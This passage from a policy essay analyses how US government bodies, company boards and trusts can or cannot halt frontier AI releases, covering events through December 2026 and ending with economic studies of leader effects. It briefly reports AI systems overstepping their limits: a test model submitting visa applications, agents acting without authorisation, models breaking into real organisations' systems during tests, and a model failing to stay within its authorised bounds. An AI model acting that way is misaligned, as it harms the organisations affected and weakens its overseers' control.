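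American states have mostly asked companies to disclose more. Their new laws require safety plans and incident reports, and the Illinois act also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Illinois act is not yet in force. In October California passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a company that chooses and pays its own auditor to find a lenient one. An audit can show a state that a company's safeguards don't work, but it does not stop a release.

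### Voluntary testing under the June order

The federal government considered stronger powers in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An early draft of an executive order would have required government testing before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May, the draft made testing voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. Trump told reporters he worried about competition with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

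He signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which officials help choose. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

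The signed order was much like the May draft, apart from the shorter window. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, quotes a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who thought Sacks had "won the battle" over delay but "lost the war".

These tests could give the government information that few outsiders have. The NSA employs people who know how to break into computers, so it can check for itself what a model can do. But a company can refuse to take part, and the order gives officials no power to block a model because of its results. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold.

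Several AI companies had already agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department test their models, including OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI responded to the June order by asking for compulsory tests before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article points out that these tests would favour large, wealthy companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

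Agencies finished the detailed framework for the tests in August, but the White House had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. On 9 September a coalition that ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen asked Trump to publish it. The groups accepted in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and could let the largest companies capture their regulator. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

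The order's text does not support that description, but a company may find it hard to refuse. Before Mythos appeared, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models. The label barred defence contractors from using the models, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Informal pressure of this kind might stop a dangerous release, but officials might also use it to punish a company for something unrelated to safety. If the rules are secret, outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

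### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord of 29 September is one page long. Each of the six companies that signed it agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
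- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees them and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Accord does not provide for a government auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

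All four layers are inside the company or depend on someone it hires. A board committee may have real power over a chief executive, but the government gained no power over any of the four layers.

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Pete Hegseth are also members. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

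The charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks. It directs the Force to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better responses under existing law. These details come from Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Force has 120 days to report, but it can continue past that or pass its work to a government agency. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, not from Trump's announcement, which would make the report due in mid-February 2027.

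Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. The leaders told the companies that late reports and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force itself has no legal power to punish anyone, but its members' agencies do. Crowell & Moring list the FTC among the regulators investigating alleged harms from AI.

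The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can punish a company that breaks the law, which may make others more careful. But they usually act after the harm is done, and releasing a risky model is not in itself a federal crime.

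The Force and the six companies met on 3 December to set deadlines for the Accord. Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to form their internal teams by 31 December and to announce by then how they would monitor their models' behaviour. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The dates at least make it possible to see whether a company has kept its word, but the White House named no penalty for missing them.

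The table shows how these bodies and arrangements score on the four conditions. The scores are rough judgements, and those for AI are as of early December 2026.

| Body or arrangement | Own information | Independence | Legal power to halt | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1954–1974 | Partly | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | Yes at first, weaker since 2025 | Yes | Yes |
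| NIH rules on recombinant DNA | Partly | Partly | Over grants only | Yes |
| Biosecurity board, 2011–2012 | Partly | Partly | No | Briefly |
| Pathogen review of 2017 | No | Partly | No, advised on grants | Little sign of it |
| Executive order of 2025 on pathogens | Partly | From scientists, not from the president | Over federal money only | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for the European market | Untested |
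| Illinois audits | Through auditors | Depends on who picks them | Not through an audit | Not yet in force |
| June 2026 testing order | If the company agrees | Partly | No | No power to use |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No power to use |
| Super Intelligence Force | Mostly from companies | From companies in part, not from the president | No | Warnings only |

### The case for self-policing and the critics' reply

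The administration's main argument is that a foreign rival could take the lead in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because an adversary that led in AI would create dangers the United States could not easily handle. In an interview on 12 October that MeriTalk reported, Kupor said there was "no magical kill switch" and that other countries would carry on if the United States slowed down.

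He thought the companies should test their products and tell the government about problems. Outside auditors would report to the companies' boards, and officials would be able to check the results. He also pointed to existing product liability law, under which a company may have to pay for harm it causes.

Speed is another advantage of a voluntary approach. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing the Accord. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. A regulator with the power to stop projects can also stop too many of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of this, but many supporters of nuclear power blame the regulator for part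 of the cost.

Critics can accept much of this and still object to the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A company facing the competition Clayton describes will be tempted to relax its controls when a rival gets ahead, and nobody outside the company can make it keep its promises. Liability works poorly for the worst risks, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

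Kupor's argument about foreign rivals also applies better to a general slowdown than to a halt on one dangerous model. When the nuclear regulator shut five reactors in 1979, the rest of the industry kept running. Delaying a single model by a few weeks would reduce the United States' lead only slightly, unless the regulator imposed such delays constantly. Kupor also wants officials to check the companies' claims themselves. To do that, they need a legal right to see the models and some power to act on what they find, neither of which the Accord provides.

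Leaving the work to the companies also carries a legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that cooperation between competitors may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development. A law requiring the same safeguards could reduce that risk. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require many of the Accord's measures, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. None of the bill's measures listed by Crowell & Moring would let the government halt a release.

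## Boards, trusts and founders in AI companies

No American agency can order an AI company to stop training a model or hold back a release, so for now that power lies inside the companies. Whether it protects anyone depends on who holds it, what they know, who can overrule them, and whether they can use it without losing it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

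### Formal power in the main companies

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for steps such as pausing development, and it is not clear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study measured only the written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy, though outsiders have little other evidence to judge by.

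Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI. He called voluntary commitments by the leading companies the weakest design of the six, but the one that governs the most capable systems. His ratings are one person's judgement, but the contrast with medical devices, another of his cases, is clear enough, because the Food and Drug Administration can take a device off the market even if its manufacturer objects.

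Where a safety framework does not cover a decision, ordinary company law applies. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to negotiate more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Elon Musk controls xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Safety staff at these companies can recommend a halt, but the one or two people in control can reject the recommendation, and nobody else inside the company can overrule them.

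The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to avoid this. OpenAI put a charity's board in charge of the whole business, while Anthropic let trustees with no financial interest in the company elect a growing share of its directors.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 the charity's board could remove any director by a simple majority, without notice or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, who held no shares. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.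 That autumn he took his concerns to the three outsiders, and together they had the four votes needed to remove a director.

On Friday 17 November, around noon in California, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a video call with a few minutes' warning. In a public statement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made the board's job harder. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was supposed to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI, got almost no notice.

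On Saturday investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Thrive was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose money if the company collapsed. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati wanted both men back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

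By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who had left with them. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

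On Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats and accepted an investigation. Altman and Taylor's messages to staff, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman also told staff that the company had not lost any employees.

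### Why the dismissal failed

One explanation is that the charity's board failed as a check. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and no money at stake, and they thought they could no longer rely on what he told them. If they could not remove him under those conditions, it is hard to see when they could remove a chief executive. McCauley testified in Musk's later lawsuit that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and said the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner testified that there was no single cause for the dismissal but "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026). Murati, who had wanted Altman back in 2023, said he sometimes told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

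The other explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly, and a more careful board could have made it last. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its powers and had described its reasons accurately. But it also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning the main people affected, investigating fully or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI announced these findings. At the trial he blamed "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

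The WilmerHale summary is useful but not neutral. The firm reported to Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish a full report. According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Mint, quoting an investigation in The New Yorker, reports that directors believed Altman had "deceived them about internal safety protocols". Both accounts can be true if the directors' complaint was about his honesty and not about any particular product, but a board that does not trust what it hears about safety procedures cannot oversee safety well.

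The board would probably have done better if it had given Shear and the staff some evidence, warned Microsoft, and chosen an interim chief executive who agreed with the decision. But more warning would have given Altman more time to organise. Microsoft could have offered the same jobs after a careful dismissal, and the share sale would still have given employees a reason to want him back. The near-unanimous letter may overstate how they felt, because few people want to be the last to sign. Even so, the board would have needed a large part of the staff to accept a decision that might cost them a lot of money.

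Both explanations have some truth, but the failed check seems more important. OpenAI's directors controlled the charity's legal powers but not much of what made the company valuable. Its researchers could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its models. By contrast, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut five reactors in 1979, the engineers could not take the reactors to another company.

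The failure also changed who supervised OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for advanced AI, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to weaken the charity's control much further. It wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that makes profits but also has a stated public purpose. According to the *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, the charity would have become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

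OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to object. California's, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is based and incorporated. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the charity would keep control after all, and in October the two officials announced that they would not oppose a revised plan. They had secured several conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the exclusive power to appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.
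- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. This is in the agreement between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025).
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's technology and can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

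The foundation also received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025).

On paper, these terms improve on the 2023 arrangements. In 2023, the directors had to rely on Altman for much of their information. The foundation now has a right of access to the company's research and staff, and officials in two states can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises.

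The arrangement is weaker in other ways. Only two of the foundation's directors have to stay off the company's board, so most can sit on both and supervise themselves. The committee depends on the foundation's full board, which can normally change a committee's members. The power to stop releases, like the European Commission's powers, does little about training runs or the use of a model inside the company.

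Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks its attempt to do so in November 2023, though the result of that attempt supports him. Since then the foundation has added at least one director, Paul Christiano, with a record of outspoken concern about AI risk. There is no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release that the company's leaders wanted, and until it does, nobody can be sure that its power is real.

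### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission. He asked for damages, money for OpenAI's charitable work and Altman's removal from the board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI answered that he was trying to harm a competitor to xAI.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had paid at least $300,000, testified for Musk on how charities should run businesses they own. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he did not testify that it had happened. OpenAI's lawyers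 pointed out that the foundation's stake was by then worth about $200 billion and asked whether it could not afford any part of its mission.

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk promised to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline passed was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*).

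Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. A private lawsuit also proved a slow and unreliable way to enforce those promises, and it took a very rich rival to bring one. The two attorneys general are therefore the main outside check on the foundation. Both have said they will watch OpenAI closely, but they are elected, and their successors may care less.

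### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI. The trust began with five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number it elects was to grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years. Its early choices for the board were Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

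The trustees cannot stop a training run or a release. Anthropic has to notify them before certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business, but this does not let them veto those actions. Under the safety policy in force in 2025, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before going ahead. If the trustees objected, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Those directors would then need a majority on the board to overrule or dismiss Amodei. That could work over months but would be slow if a release were a few days away.

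A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust or take away its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic did not disclose its size when it announced the arrangement. The company included this provision because the trust was an experiment and might make serious mistakes that nobody else could correct. But shareholders are also the most likely to object if the trust's directors stop a profitable release. Investors and staff at OpenAI had to use informal pressure to force out the directors, whereas Anthropic's shareholders would have a legal way to do much the same thing.

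The trust has influenced who governs Anthropic, but there is no public example of it blocking something the company's leaders wanted to do. The trustees may have more effect in private, as trusted advisers often do.

### The pledge to pause

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans and reports on risk.

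The board had the power to approve the change. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to give their opinion but could not block an amendment.

Anthropic has a point that a careful developer who stops while others carry on loses influence and may not make the world safer. But that was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise, and it withdrew the promise as competition became fiercer and keeping it became more likely to put the company at a disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues, writing before the rewrite, found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Outsiders can learn about a company's intentions from a promise it can cancel by itself, but such a promise does not act as a check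 on the company.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work anyway. On 18 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after another incident, it said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

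Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

As far as is publicly known, the companies' leaders made all of these decisions. OpenAI's safety committee could have blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and may have had a part in the decision, but reports attribute it to the company. Reports did not attribute either of Anthropic's pauses to its board or its trust. No outsider had the power to order any of these decisions, although press coverage and official investigations probably made it harder for the companies to carry on as before.

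These decisions are good evidence that leaders can stop expensive work in a competitive market. OpenAI gave up a planned release of a new model, a bigger visible sacrifice than Anthropic had ever made under its original pledge. But most of the pauses followed incidents that had already affected other organisations, and the leaders also decided how long to wait. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the company to judge when it had met that condition.

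The leaders also need to know that something is wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May. They did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. During those two months, Altman had the authority to stop the tests but apparently did not know that he should.

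### Embedded evaluators

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that the industry should improve AI capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's other two proposed steps, industry coordination and cooperation between governments, need other people's agreement, and he thought the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

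Both men made this commitment as leaders of their companies, and no regulator required it. It could deal with part of the problem of May to July, because an evaluator inside the company might notice a warning sign or ask about it sooner. If the evaluators are free to publish, it would also give the public information that does not depend on the chief executive's honesty.

Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the evaluators lack a supervisor's independence and powers. A bank does not directly hire and pay its supervisor, so it cannot cut off the supervisor's funding after a disagreement. The supervisor can also follow steps known in advance, from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or revoke a licence. An evaluator with employee-level access but none of these powers is closer to an auditor. Rosenbacke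 and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. The auditors and board committees that the White House Accord requires have the same weakness.

The bank comparison is less encouraging in the case of Credit Suisse. Switzerland's regulator had wide powers over the bank and had worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in March 2023.

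### "Who Can Say No?"

In a paper published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every AI company to answer three questions publicly: who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead; who outside checks that decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never tested its power to stop should say so.

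A company could start by publishing two documents on its own. The first is a governance map, which would show who can stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. It would also show who can override each of those people and which body must be told when that happens.

The second is a decision register, which would record who supplied the evidence for each important decision, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible. An independent supervisor would see the whole record, including the names of objectors, which would otherwise stay secret so that junior employees could object safely. The company would also have to list every AI agent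 it runs, with its owner, purpose and expiry date.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that these documents would not stop anything by themselves. They want a contract to follow that would let an independent team, paid from a common fund, halt the three kinds of action. This power would take effect only once enough companies had joined, so that the first to sign would not be put at a disadvantage. After that they want a law, because a company could leave the contract when it faced an expensive halt. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

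A known risk of the register is that people who expect blame may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can lower his death rate by refusing very sick patients. The paper proposes judging whether someone handled the evidence and objections properly, not whether the decision turned out well. That should help, though after a disaster few people will judge the process separately from the outcome.

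The map would help outsiders more, because they now often have to guess who could stop a release. But it could also mislead them. A map of OpenAI in early November 2023 would have correctly shown that four directors could dismiss Altman and that nobody could legally override them. It would not have shown Microsoft's ability to hire the staff or the employees' interest in the share sale. A test would probably have missed both too, since a company can rehearse shutting down a training run much more easily than a fight with its investors.

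That kind of pressure has probably grown since. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should make independent supervision a condition of doing business with an AI company. In 2023 Microsoft's support helped Altman defeat his board. Under the proposed condition, a cloud provider would instead have to back the supervisor and threaten to cut off one of its largest customers. Few providers are likely to do that unless a law requires it.

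## How much individual leaders matter: the evidence

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their companies' work in 2026, apparently on their own authority. Another leader might have carried on or stopped sooner, or the break-ins and publicity might have led almost anyone to make the same decision. A leader effect is the part of an outcome that would have differed under another leader in the same circumstances. Nobody can observe it directly, because each situation has only one leader.

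Comparing leaders' records does not solve the problem, because circumstances affect who holds office. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions and that coups are less likely when growth is good. A leader who loses office in a slump may therefore look incompetent, and his successor may get the credit for a recovery that was coming anyway. Circumstances can also make a decision look more personal than it was. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, but the military strongly favoured it, and another president might well have done the same.

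### Leaders who died in office

The economists Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for changes of leader that were unrelated to the economy. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and Jones and Olken had enough growth data to study 57 of the deaths. They excluded assassinations because killers may respond to conditions in the country.

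For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, excluding the year of the death. They measured the size of the change, not its direction, because a death can remove a good leader or a bad one. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year afterwards. Across all 57 deaths, the rises and falls in growth roughly cancelled out.

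A country's growth varies from year to year, so its average growth in the five years before a leader's death will differ from the average in the five years after, even if the leader made no difference. If yearly growth has variance σ², the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken divided the squared change at each death by that amount and averaged the results. Without any leader effect the average should be close to 1, but it was 1.31. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the excess over 1 implies that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five in six leaders, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. Over ten years that would make a country about 16 percent richer than it would be under an average leader. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader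 had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

Jones and Olken found that leaders affected economic growth in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest under autocrats who faced no political parties or legislature, and there was no detectable effect in democracies.

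That last result has two weaknesses. Only 22 of the deaths were in democracies, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The test also compares each leader with his successor, so it would find nothing if elections kept producing similar people, even if a very different leader would have changed a great deal. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that they could not rule out an effect. Decisions about dangerous technologies resemble decisions about war more than they resemble economic growth, so the uncertainty about war limits how far these findings apply to them.

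Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached similar results by another method. They measured how closely changes in economic growth matched changes of leader between 1876 and 2010. Then they shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping the length of each term, and measured again. The true order fitted better than 997 of the 1,000 shuffled orders. They estimated that differences between leaders explain about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. They found little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies, and strong evidence in countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy.

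Economists still disagree about how much leaders matter in democracies. William Easterly and Steven Pennings estimated each leader's contribution separately and, as Berry and Fowler report, found that leaders accounted for at least as much variation in democracies as in autocracies. But their paper *Leader Value Added* (2020) also found that few leaders had a contribution large enough to distinguish from chance. There is therefore much better evidence that leaders differ than about which ones are good.

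### Assassinations that failed

Luck often decides whether an assassin succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded close to where he had been speaking. Leaders who survive attacks can therefore be usefully compared with leaders who are killed. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, applied this idea to attacks on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They found 298 attempts, 59 of which killed the leader.

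A country whose autocrat was assassinated was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt, and the change tended to last. No such effect appeared when the assassinated leader headed a democracy. Assassinations also changed the intensity of small conflicts.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of a leader's death from the effect of a narrow escape. An autocrat who survives may arrest his opponents, which would make the countries where assassins succeeded look more democratic. Even so, whether a bomb goes off a few minutes early or late can affect how a country is governed for years. In both studies, leaders mattered most where few others could restrain them.

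### Who wants the bomb and who gets it

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied whether having once taken part in an attempt to overthrow a government affects a leader's decision to build nuclear weapons. They examined 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, 41 of whom pursued the bomb. They expected former rebels to value national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection, and accept more risk.

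In one statistical model, a former rebel had nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for another leader in identical circumstances. Both figures are high because of how the calculation was set up. In the raw data for the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in 8.4 percent of their years in office, almost four times the 2.2 percent for other leaders.

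Former rebels made up 29 of the 41 leaders who pursued the bomb. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of those 29, because both countries changed leaders often during their programmes and many of their politicians had fought in the wartime resistance. Fuhrmann and Horowitz got a similar result when they counted only the start of each programme, which partly answers the objection that these two countries inflate the total.

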